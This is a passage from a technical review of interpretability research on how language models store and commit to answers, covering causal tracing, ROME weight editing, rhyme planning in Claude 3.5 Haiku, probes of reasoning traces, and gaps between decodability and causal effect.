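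The example also shows that logit differences can miss a head's contribution. "Paris" leads "Rome" by 3 entirely because of the subject and leads "French" by 3 entirely because of the relation. A researcher who compared "Paris" only with other capitals would conclude that relation heads contribute nothing. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the work on "Mary" and "John", which explains how GPT-2 Small picks the right name but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

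To check that the contributions matter, they removed the direct path to the logits from each kind of component in turn. On the ten capital prompts, the intact model's loss (the average negative log-probability of the right answer) was 1.41. Removing the direct path raised the loss by 67% for subject heads, 91% for mixed heads, 206% for relation heads and 223% for the MLP blocks.

The division by source token is less clean in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, one head that read only from the relation's tokens still favored each athlete's own sport. This preference disappeared when Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the athlete's name, so facts about the athlete must have reached those tokens first. Blocking attention only from the last position to the subject would miss this route.

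*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (November 2026) also found parallel routes in four open models, for facts that change over time. In one route, the date changes the state at the subject's last token. In the other, information about the date reaches the last position directly, and MLP blocks there turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models used both routes for most questions, and the routes' contributions added up.

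### When swapping the country stops mattering

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the depth at which the subject's state loses its influence. One test copied a state from a donor prompt, such as one asking for the capital of Japan, into a recipient prompt, such as one asking for the capital of France. Copying the state at the subject, here the country's name, produced the donor's answer in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers, but in only 2–4% in late ones. When the state at the last position was copied instead, the rate rose with depth from about 2% to 88–97%. The test used 83 cases from eight families of prompts, which also included verb tenses, plurals and chemical symbols.

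A second test changed the relation instead. The donor asked for the language of France, so the swap succeeded if the recipient answered "French". The "effect" columns give the first tested layer at which swaps at the last position began to succeed more than 40% of the time:

| Model | Layers | Relation takes effect | Subject takes effect | Influence moves from subject to last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
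| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18–20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 20–22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24–26 |

To test whether the relation swap worked by copying the donor's finished answer, Agarwal used a donor that asked for the language of Japan. At the best layer for each model, the recipient run answered "French", the language of its own country, in 79–86% of cases and "Japanese" in at most 11%. So in the middle layers the last position holds the request for a language, but not yet the country it concerns.

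This agrees with the order that Geva and colleagues found by blocking attention. The size of the gap is less certain. It ranged from 4 to 20 layers with success thresholds between 20% and 50%, mostly because the relation's influence builds up gradually. In Llama-3.2-3B, raising the threshold from 40% to 50% moves the relation's layer from 6 to 14.

Agarwal describes the result as deferred commitment to the subject. As with Jacopin's swaps at subject tokens, the switch shows only the point at which the output stops depending on the model's state at the country token. The model could work out the capital earlier, at "France", or later, at "is".

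### Where tracing points and where editing works

Meng and colleagues tested their account of storage by changing the weights of a single MLP block. Their editing method, ROME, treats the block's second matrix, $W$, as a memory that returns a value vector when given a key vector. The key $k_*$ is the block's internal activation at the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is an output vector chosen by optimization to make the model give a new answer, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris. The edited matrix is

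$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying the edited matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from ordinary text, limits how much the edit changes the outputs for other keys. On 10,000 test facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing works best at the layer where tracing locates a fact, as it should if editing works by replacing a stored fact, and found almost no relation. For each of 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, measured as a share of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained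 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so that one layer probably accounts for much of the variation and leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest relationship appeared in an artificial task that used the same noisy subjects as causal tracing.

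The reason is that tracing shows which states carry information about the fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the output. ROME optimizes $v_*$ for the final answer, so it can override the old fact from a layer that normally contributes little to it. Similarly, if layer 2 of the toy model added 5 to $u$ instead of −1, the model would answer A even with $s = -1$ and $r = 0$, although layer 2 never handles the signal. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

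### Many sets of layers for the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers have to process the subject. It uses 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), and each model answered all of its prompts correctly with a single token.

Their first operation, called lock, copies the subject's state after a given layer into all later layers at the same position, so the subject gets no further processing. On average, the earliest layer at which the answer survived was 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. Agarwal found that swapping the subject's state in the similar Llama-3-8B changed the answer until about layer 20. These results are compatible because the state can be ready long before attention has finished reading it.

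The second operation, isolate, tests a chosen set of layers. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", each chosen layer receives the subject's state directly from the previous chosen layer. The skipped layers receive states from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name in place of Merkel's. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. Hochman and colleagues built each path by skipping as many layers as possible at each step.

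Paths had 5.91 steps on average in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the starting vector. At least one layer could be skipped in 33.1% of Llama's paths and 78.6% of Qwen's. So usually no single layer retrieved the fact, and often no unbroken block of layers did either.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search end at a later layer, it found a different working path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer, ending on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. In about a third of prompts, the start of one path could be joined to the end of the other. They suggest that this redundancy explains the mismatch between tracing and editing, because an edit can work at any step the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored. That is plausible, but they did not test any edits.

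The results also suggest that adding facts to the subject and extracting them overlap. In one test, the layers up to the end of the path held Bill Gates's states, and all later layers held Merkel's finished state. Llama lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Later tokens therefore seem to use the subject's unfinished states too. Some of these failures could instead come from the misleading information about Gates.

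The new study is consistent with the broad order of the earlier account, in which most of the necessary work on the subject happens early and the last position collects the result later. But it undermines the idea of a continuous stage in which particular MLP layers look up a fact. It is unclear how much the alternative paths matter in practice. They may never operate in a normal run, and their depth depends on the intervention. When Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers an earlier state of the same subject instead of Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended almost four layers later, at layer 17.73 on average, and the main paths hardly changed.

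The table collects the results for prompts of this kind. Empty cells mark what none of these studies measured.

| Measurement | Position | Depth | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map for capitals | Country's name | Layer 3 | The capital is decodable from the country's state |
| Causal tracing, Meng and colleagues | Subject's last token | Strongest at layer 15 of 48 | Restoring this state recovers almost half of the lost probability |
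| Lock, Hochman and colleagues | Subject | Layer 4.61 of 32 or 7.97 of 36, on average | The subject needs no further processing |
| Blocking attention, Geva and colleagues | From the last position to the subject | Middle and upper layers | The prediction needs information that moves here |
| Trained probe for the answer | Last position | | |
| Logit lens, Lv and colleagues | Last position | Layer 10, numbered 0 to 11 | The capital overtakes the country's name |
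| Direct logit attribution, Chughtai and colleagues | Last position | | Several partial contributions add up to the answer |
| Stabilization depth | Last position | | |
| Subject swap, Agarwal | Country's name | Stops working around layers 20–22 of 32 in Llama-3-8B | The output no longer depends on this state |
| Weight editing, Hase and colleagues | Subject's last token | Works at every tested layer except the last of 28 | Changing weights here can change the answer |

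## Answers settled at an earlier token

In factual recall, the model does much of its processing of "France" at that word's token, and the result moves to the last position later. The model can also prepare a word many tokens before writing it, or reach an answer partway through a long piece of written reasoning.

A result computed at one token can reach later tokens in two ways. The first is through attention. Attention in layer 21 reads the states that earlier tokens have after layer 20, so a result first computed in layer 20 is available to later tokens only from layer 21 upwards. The second is through the generated text. If the model outputs the result as a token, that token enters the first layer at the next step, so every layer can use it.

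Suppose a 30-layer model is about to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Layers 1 to 18 computed the word at the preceding line break, and a head in layer 24 now copies it to the last position. A probe, a lens and direct logit attribution applied at the last position would all point to layer 24. That is where the word reaches the last position, but it was already determined several tokens earlier and six layers lower.

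### A rhyme prepared at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found such a case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced where "rabbit" came from using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, the type of feature model Jacopin later used.

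Important features were active at the line break, before the model began the second line of the rhyme. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted "rabbit" at the last position. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, looking for a word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened at one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a feature for "green" from another poem. The intervention changed the probability of the final word only when made at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line could end in "habit".

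In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" and let the model write the whole line. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", so the injected word overrode the rhyme. One line listed as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word.

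*What's the plan?* (2026) sets two conditions for successful planning. An internal state has to cause the later goal word, and the words in between have to make that word more likely. The couplet about the carrot meets both. But meeting them doesn't show that the model had committed to "rabbit" at the line break, because "habit" was also active there and could replace it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. Their tracing method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a later token attends to the line break, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. Jacopin's experiments on open models reproduced only the dependence on a single position.

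### Readable at one token, used from another

A rhyme can be decodable at the line break even if the model never uses it from there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break clearly outperformed that baseline, and they also did better than probes at the next token.

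They then swapped states between first lines with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as lines ending in "fright" and "fear". When they replaced the state at the line break in every layer, 67% of the second lines written by Gemma-3-27B rhymed with the donor's line. In the other 13 models, at most 7% did. Swapping the state at the rhyme word itself worked in 75–85% of cases in the largest model of each family. Most of these models therefore seem to use the state at the rhyme word when producing the rhyme, even though the state at the line break also carries information about it.

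In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break. Swaps at the rhyme word stopped working around layer 30, while swaps at the line break began to work and peaked at 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information between the two tokens. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, 57% of the lines took the donor's rhyme.

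These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, and success at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui also counted any word with the right rhyme as a success, so Gemma could be storing only the required sound at the line break and choosing the word later. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude represents specific candidate words at the line break.

### Information that happens to be useful later

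A state can also predict later tokens even if the model did not prepare for them. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a state contains information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at the current token because later tokens will need it. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful for predicting later ones. In a courtroom scene, for example, representing the courtroom helps predict the next word and many words after it.

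One way to distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs is to train a "myopic" model, in which each token's computation is trained only to predict the next token. If an ordinarily trained model predicts much better than the myopic one, pre-caching probably matters. Transformers learned pre-caching on a synthetic task. On natural language, breadcrumbs explained the results better, though pre-caching became more important in larger models.

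The text so far may also make later developments predictable to any reader. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested this on 2,000 stories by four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another model labelled each main event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world of the story. At the end of an event, linear probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did. However, their clear advantage over predictors that used only the preceding text was limited to the next event. The longer-range success may therefore reflect what the story already makes likely, and doesn't by itself show that the model has planned four events ahead.

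### The candidate about to be named

Written reasoning creates a similar problem because it often mentions several possible answers before the conclusion. The experiment by Han and colleagues in the first section showed that the state just before a name can reveal that name but little about the eventual answer. A probe for the final answer can therefore succeed just because the model is about to write that answer.

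The timing of the signal supports this explanation. Han and colleagues aligned the reasoning texts at the point where the conclusion first names the answer. Their probe identified the answer in 18% of cases sixteen tokens before that point, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the name and 86% one token before it, then fell back to 39% two tokens after it. If the probe were reading a stored decision, it is not obvious why its accuracy would drop so soon after the model wrote the answer.

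These probes used the last layer, where one would expect information about the next token to dominate, so Han and colleagues repeated the test at four earlier layers, just before wrong candidates' names. At layer 16 of 32, the probes could read neither the upcoming name nor the eventual answer. From layer 20 on, they could read the upcoming name in 91–97% of cases, but their accuracy for the eventual answer stayed at about 20%.

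In an experiment they treat as exploratory, they also replaced the layer-20 state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The change in name is largely expected, because a state just before a name has to contain the information later layers use to write it. The small effect on the answer suggests that the coming name and the eventual answer can be largely independent.

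The result was reversed in a second setting, where Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the probes could draw on all preceding positions in the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested the probes at points where the next option the model would name differed from its final answer. At layer 22, accuracy exceeded a simple baseline by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 points for the next option. Even before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning, the probe for the final answer was 40 points above its baseline. When the model's final answer was wrong, this probe predicted that wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

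The two settings differ in model, task, position and type of probe. Han and colleagues tried to find out which difference mattered, but their probes for the coming name didn't train reliably on the puzzles. The task seems a likely cause. Without written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on the puzzles, so there may have been no early answer to find. Many MMLU questions, by contrast, ask about facts that a model can recall at once.

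### Interrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also stop a model partway through its reasoning and ask for the answer, which requires no probe. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) did this with three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The model from each stage produced one reasoning text per problem for 77 additions of four-digit or six-digit numbers. Dalton cut the texts at natural boundaries, such as the end of a calculation step, and gave each partial text to all three versions with a cue to answer.

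On texts that eventually reached the right sum, the models could often answer correctly before any reasoning. Their accuracy then dropped sharply after the first few steps and recovered near the end. Half-finished reasoning probably makes the models more likely to answer with a partial result, so the drop doesn't mean they lost the information.

Dalton counts a model as committed from the first boundary after which all its answers are correct. Halfway through the reasoning, 0–19% of cases had reached that point, depending on which version wrote the text and which one answered. At most 44% had reached it by 80% of the way through, and 40–84% had by the end.

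Dalton contrasts this late commitment with probes for the carries in the addition, which were about equally accurate after the first and last training stages. At the end of the prompt, the probes recovered the carry into a column with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But they were weak during the reasoning, with only 57–61% accuracy two-thirds of the way through.

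Probes for the digits of the sum did even worse, at 19–23% compared with a baseline of 25%. Yet at the end of the prompt, where these probes also failed, the models could often give the whole sum when asked. Perhaps the probes missed this ability because each had at most 192 training problems. A model can also answer without already having the finished sum in its state, because the request for an answer starts a new computation, which could work out the sum from the prompt.

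### A sharp rise in confidence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used interruptions too, but reached a different conclusion about when models commit. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. After each sentence of reasoning, they ended the reasoning, added a phrase that introduces the final answer, and recorded the probability $p_i$ of the model's top choice. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

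$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Some increase must always be the largest, just as some layer must be the steepest in the Hard Decision Layer method, but here the largest was usually much larger than any other. In 3,119 reasoning texts by gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary often came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. Confidence then stayed above the midpoint between its value without reasoning and its value with the full text, even when the model went on to question or recheck its answer.

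To test whether the later sentences mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the text at the boundary, it kept its answer in only 61% of runs.

This comparison probably understates how much the later text can affect the answer. The first test left the successful early reasoning intact, while the second removed later text in which the model might have noticed the errors. Scalena and colleagues also acknowledge that asking for an answer pushes the model to commit when it might otherwise have kept deliberating.

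### Preference before a verdict

Zhang and colleagues avoid both trained probes and a single forced answer. At every token before the verdict, they calculate how probable the model considers each possible verdict as the immediate continuation. For a yes-or-no question, the preference is

$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no})$$

where $P_t$ adds up the probabilities of the chosen wordings for each verdict. Their definition of commitment, given in the first section, requires a lasting preference for the eventual answer by a set margin. They put that margin at 2, which corresponds to 88% of the probability shared by the two answers.

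In one task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote a five-line response that ended with a verdict on whether the sum of four numbers was even. The verdict appeared after 43 tokens on average, and the model's preference between the possible verdicts had settled 17 tokens earlier. When the task was to compare two sums, the verdict came after about 37 tokens and the preference settled 31 tokens before it, so the preference was stable almost from the start. In eight comparisons that the model got wrong, it settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before giving it.

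The lead depends on when the answer counts as having appeared. If a response has already stated that the sum is 42, a reader knows the verdict before the model writes "yes". In a replication with stricter response formats, the lead was shorter but still positive. The choice of wordings can also affect $\delta_t$. A commitment can be dated only after the response is complete, because the definition requires that the preference not change later. When Zhang and colleagues edited internal states, $\delta_t$ shifted slightly but the final answer didn't reliably change.

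### What the four studies disagree about

| Study | How it reads the answer | When commitment begins | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Trained probes | No definition | The coming name dominates on puzzles, the final answer on MMLU |
| Dalton | Interrupts and asks | From the first boundary after which every answer is correct | At most 19% of cases by halfway |
| Scalena and colleagues | Interrupts and measures confidence | At the largest rise in confidence | Often well before the reasoning ends |
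| Zhang and colleagues | Probabilities of specified verdicts | When the eventual answer leads by a set margin and keeps its lead | 17–31 tokens before the verdict |

Dalton's late commitment and the early boundary found by Scalena and colleagues appear to conflict most clearly, partly because they rest on different definitions. Dalton requires the correct sum, so a model that settles early on a wrong sum never counts as committed. Scalena and colleagues compare each answer with the model's final answer, correct or not.

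The results also depend on which examples are selected. Scalena and colleagues excluded every case where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and such cases produce the early success and later drop in Dalton's experiment. Written addition also tends to produce the sum one digit at a time, so the text may not contain enough information to work out the whole answer until the last column.

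The evidence conflicts on whether further reasoning can change an answer the model could already give. In Dalton's experiment it often did, at least when the model had to answer partway through its working. Scalena and colleagues found that confidence stayed high after the boundary. Applying their method to Dalton's additions without excluding the easy cases would show whether the difference comes from the task or from excluding those cases.

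On puzzles with several candidate answers, Han and colleagues' probe couldn't recover the eventual answer 16 tokens before the model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues measured long leads using the model's own probabilities on yes-or-no arithmetic. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies applied their methods to different texts.

None of these definitions identifies the layer where the model settled its answer. Once the reasoning text contains the answer, the last position can copy it through attention. A lens or probe at that position may then show the answer appearing at layer 25, for example, whether the model worked it out one sentence earlier or twenty.

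## Where the measurements disagree, and which inferences fail

An answer can be easy to decode at the last position only because attention has just copied it from earlier text. Decoding it there does not by itself show that the model uses the information, that it will output the answer, or that this is the layer to edit. Researchers are often tempted to draw these conclusions, but experiments have produced counterexamples to each, although some are weaker than they look.

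### "The answer is decodable here, so the model uses it here"

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. The model cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It takes its answer from an extra classification token, which gathers information from the patches through attention.

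Linear probes recovered the count from the classification token in the middle layers with over 90% accuracy. Huang and Chang then copied this token's state from a run on an image with two objects into a run on an image with one. The model still answered 1 when they copied the state in the middle layers, and changed its answer to 2 only when they copied it in the final layers.

A failed swap doesn't prove that the model ignores the count in the classification token, though. After the swap, the patches still come from the image with one object, and later attention blocks can write information from them into the token again. Huang and Chang suggest a similar explanation but call it preliminary. Stopping the classification token from attending to the patches after the middle layers would test it. If the model still counted correctly, the count already in the token would be enough.

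Probes on the patches containing objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy in the final layers, where swapping those patches no longer had any effect. The architecture explains at least part of this, since no information can move from a patch to the classification token after the last attention block.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe reads with what affects the model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly, and used a probe direction at layer 20 of 42 that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They split the state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Only two of the 16 features most aligned with the probe direction were also among the 16 where a small change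 most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

Removing different parts of the state changed the model's answer at these rates:

| Removed at layer 20 | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by both alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features ranking high for both the probe and the model's choice | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
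| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The result is narrower than the paper's title. The probe's direction did affect the output, and the features most aligned with it mattered more than random ones. But a feature's importance to the model can't be inferred from its alignment with the probe, partly because an aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little. The gap shrank in a test on held-out statements, where removing features shared by both rankings changed 12.2% of answers and removing features favored only by the probe changed 8.5%. These results all come from one model, one layer and one task.

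*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes detected violations of the Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy, but removing a probe's direction had almost no effect and did no more harm than removing a random one. Removing one of the two states entirely, at every step, lowered the share of correctly filled cells by 19.3 percentage points.

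The best reply to such null results is that the ablation may have left the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a state stores an answer $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The original probe now fails, but a newly trained one can read the second coordinate. If later layers also read the second coordinate, the output stays the same, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the output doesn't depend on $y$.

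Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. When Jiang removed one probe direction and refitted the probe, it regained almost all of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang then kept removing directions and refitting until no linear probe did better than chance. Deleting all of these directions lowered the accuracy of two small pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting equally many random directions lowered it by less than 3%.

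Rodrigues and Kang removed only single directions, so the network they studied may still use the information their probes found. Jiang's method removes only what a linear probe can read. If the output doesn't change afterward, the model could still be using a nonlinear version of the same information.

### "The answer is not decodable here, so this state has no effect"

Conversely, the states of object patches in the counting model can affect the answer at layers where linear probes recover the count from them only poorly. Huang and Chang took two images that both contained object A, one of which also contained object B. They copied the state of A's patch from the two-object run into the one-object run. The patch itself looked the same in both images, but copying its state in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2.

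Further swaps suggest that the patch carries some information about the other objects, but not an exact count. When the donor image had three objects and the recipient had one, swapping the shared object's patch raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. With a four-object donor, the answer rose to 2 at layers 6–8 (counting from 0) and returned to 1 in later layers. A probe that has to pick one of ten counts could easily miss such partial information, but one trained to detect whether the image contains any other object might find it, so these states may still be readable.

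Steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal state during a run, provides more examples in language models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* covers 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf averaged the last position's state over prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over prompts without them. The difference is called a function vector, and adding it to the model's state on a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task.

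Nadaf counted steering as successful if the model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. The answer counted as decodable if a logit lens placed it among the top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at its best layer. The 72 combinations of task and model fell into these groups:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| The lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| The lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

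Nadaf found more cases where steering worked but the answer was not decodable than cases of the reverse, which Nadaf had expected to be common. In the clearest case, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right capital 88% of the time when Nadaf added the vector at layer 4, but the lens ranked the capital in the top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts at every layer. Across the tasks, steering tended to work best at layers 2–8, while answers tended to become decodable only at layers 28–32.

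However, the two measurements come from different runs. Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the vector, and the vector adds information from the worked examples. The vector probably specifies which task to perform, and later layers then work out the answer from the country in the prompt. It doesn't contain the answer itself, because the same vector has to work for every country.

The toy model shows how such a gap can arise. In the run with $s = -1$ and $r = 0$, adding 2 to $v$ after layer 1 changes the final output from B to A. A logit lens at that point shows a tie with or without the edit, and in the edited run it first ranks A above B after layer 3. The edit changes the output only because a later layer turns $v$ into a logit.

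Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the lens found an object's color in 1.2% of cases without the steering vector and 91.8% with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found capitals in at most 7.8% of cases even with the vector. This is odd if the test included the last layer, where the lens shows the model's own ranking of the next token. A difference in scoring probably explains it. The steering test counts the answer anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens test counts it only as the next token, so a model that writes "the city of" before the capital would pass the steering test but fail the lens test.

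Two follow-up tests with other readout methods don't settle whether the information is really missing. In the first, Nadaf trained a restricted tuned lens that can rescale and shift each coordinate of the state but can't mix coordinates, so it can't undo a rotation the way the full tuned lens can. The answer was readable with this lens in only one of 14 cases (the count of cases that the logit lens missed is slightly different in this test). In the other 13, the answer could still be readable with a full matrix.

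In the second test, a small neural network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases in the table. Its failures in the other five are weak evidence that the answer wasn't decodable. In Gemma-2-9B, the logit lens found 93% of capitals, but the same type of network found none at any tested layer. Nadaf tested each network on inputs absent from its training data, so most of the capitals it had to name were probably missing from its training labels.

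Three of the five remaining cases involve the colors of objects. That task has only about eight colors, so a network can place the right one in its top ten just by learning the list. Networks trained on shuffled labels scored as high as those trained on real ones. That control rules out a claim that the networks identified each object's color, but a top-ten score can't show that the information was absent.

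### "The answer is decodable, so the model will output it"

Probes can recover correct answers when the model's output is wrong, and the gap may be very large. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested this with questions about cause and effect whose correct answers contradict common sense. For example, one prompt describes a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained linear probes on questions whose answers agree with common sense, then applied them to 80 questions whose answers contradict it.

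In all eight models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), the probes recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35.0–52.5% of the time. A logit lens at the probed depth was right 50.0–58.3% of the time, so the information was present there, but the unembedding didn't reliably turn it into the right answer.

Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% of the time when it chose between two options that stated opposite causal directions. Ding and Zhang conclude that the model has the answer but the yes-or-no format fails to bring it out. But choosing between two directions is a different question, and possibly an easier one.

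An intervention gives only weak support for this conclusion. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced the last position's state at layer 27 with the state from a matched question that agreed with common sense. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, but choosing each answer by coin toss would correct about 21. Layer 27 is also at the end of the model's 28 layers, so the copied state may contain little more than the other question's finished answer.

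Ding and Zhang also computed the main direction along which the state changes when a question's cause and effect are reversed. Pushing the state along this direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. But removing the direction reduced the difference between the model's output probabilities for a question and its reversed version by 96%. Removing a random direction left that difference essentially unchanged. The model therefore seems to use the direction to distinguish the two questions, even though moving along it isn't enough to correct the answer.

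The most serious problem is that the correct label partly coincided with the format of the question, so the probes may have detected the format rather than the correct label. Ding and Zhang acknowledge this and rely on a second set of questions designed to separate the two. On that set, the probe and the output of Qwen2.5-14B were both right on every question, which supports the probe but shows no gap between it and the output. They also reproduced the gap with five differently worded prompts, although probes trained on one wording were only 67% accurate on average when tested on another.

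If the gap between what a probe decodes and what the model outputs is real, late layers might be suppressing the right answer, as Datta and colleagues proposed for letter counting, or no layer might be writing it into the output strongly enough. Han and colleagues found that, in written reasoning, a probe can also succeed because the model is about to mention a word that isn't its final answer.

Lens readings tend to follow the output more closely than probe readings do. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a logit lens to Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of prompt, including arithmetic and geography questions. At the best layer for each kind, the lens's top token was correct on 47–95% of the prompts the model answered correctly and on at most 17% of those it got wrong. This is partly because the best layers were among the last three of 26, so few layers remained to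 change the answer.

### "The answer is readable here, so intervene here"

Billa mainly asked whether readability can help researchers choose a layer for steering, and used a different kind of steering vector from Nadaf. To steer towards "November", Billa took the average state on prompts with that answer and subtracted the average state on similar prompts with other answers. Adding the difference to the model's state on the other prompts should make "November" more likely.

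Trained probes were a poor guide to where steering works. Logistic regression was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as months and days, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 points at the best layer for steering.

The probe's accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November". If the probe separated the same two groups that Billa used to build the vector, always guessing "not November" would have been right 97.7% of the time. The probe could also have actually told the groups apart in early layers by the words in the prompts. A vector built from those layers would then mostly contain differences in wording, which would explain why adding it didn't produce the answer.

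The logit lens was a much better guide to where steering works. For four of the five kinds of prompt, steering at the layer where the lens was most accurate had nearly the largest effect of any layer. For geography prompts, the lens was most accurate at the final layer, where steering barely worked. Excluding the final layer when choosing where to steer solved this problem.

The lens also helped predict which concepts Billa could steer. Across 24 pairs of opposing answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", the rank correlation between the lens's best accuracy and the strongest steering effect was 0.86–0.91 in five models, where 1 means identical rankings. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens could barely read and Billa could barely steer. Among pairs with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher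 in the other three.

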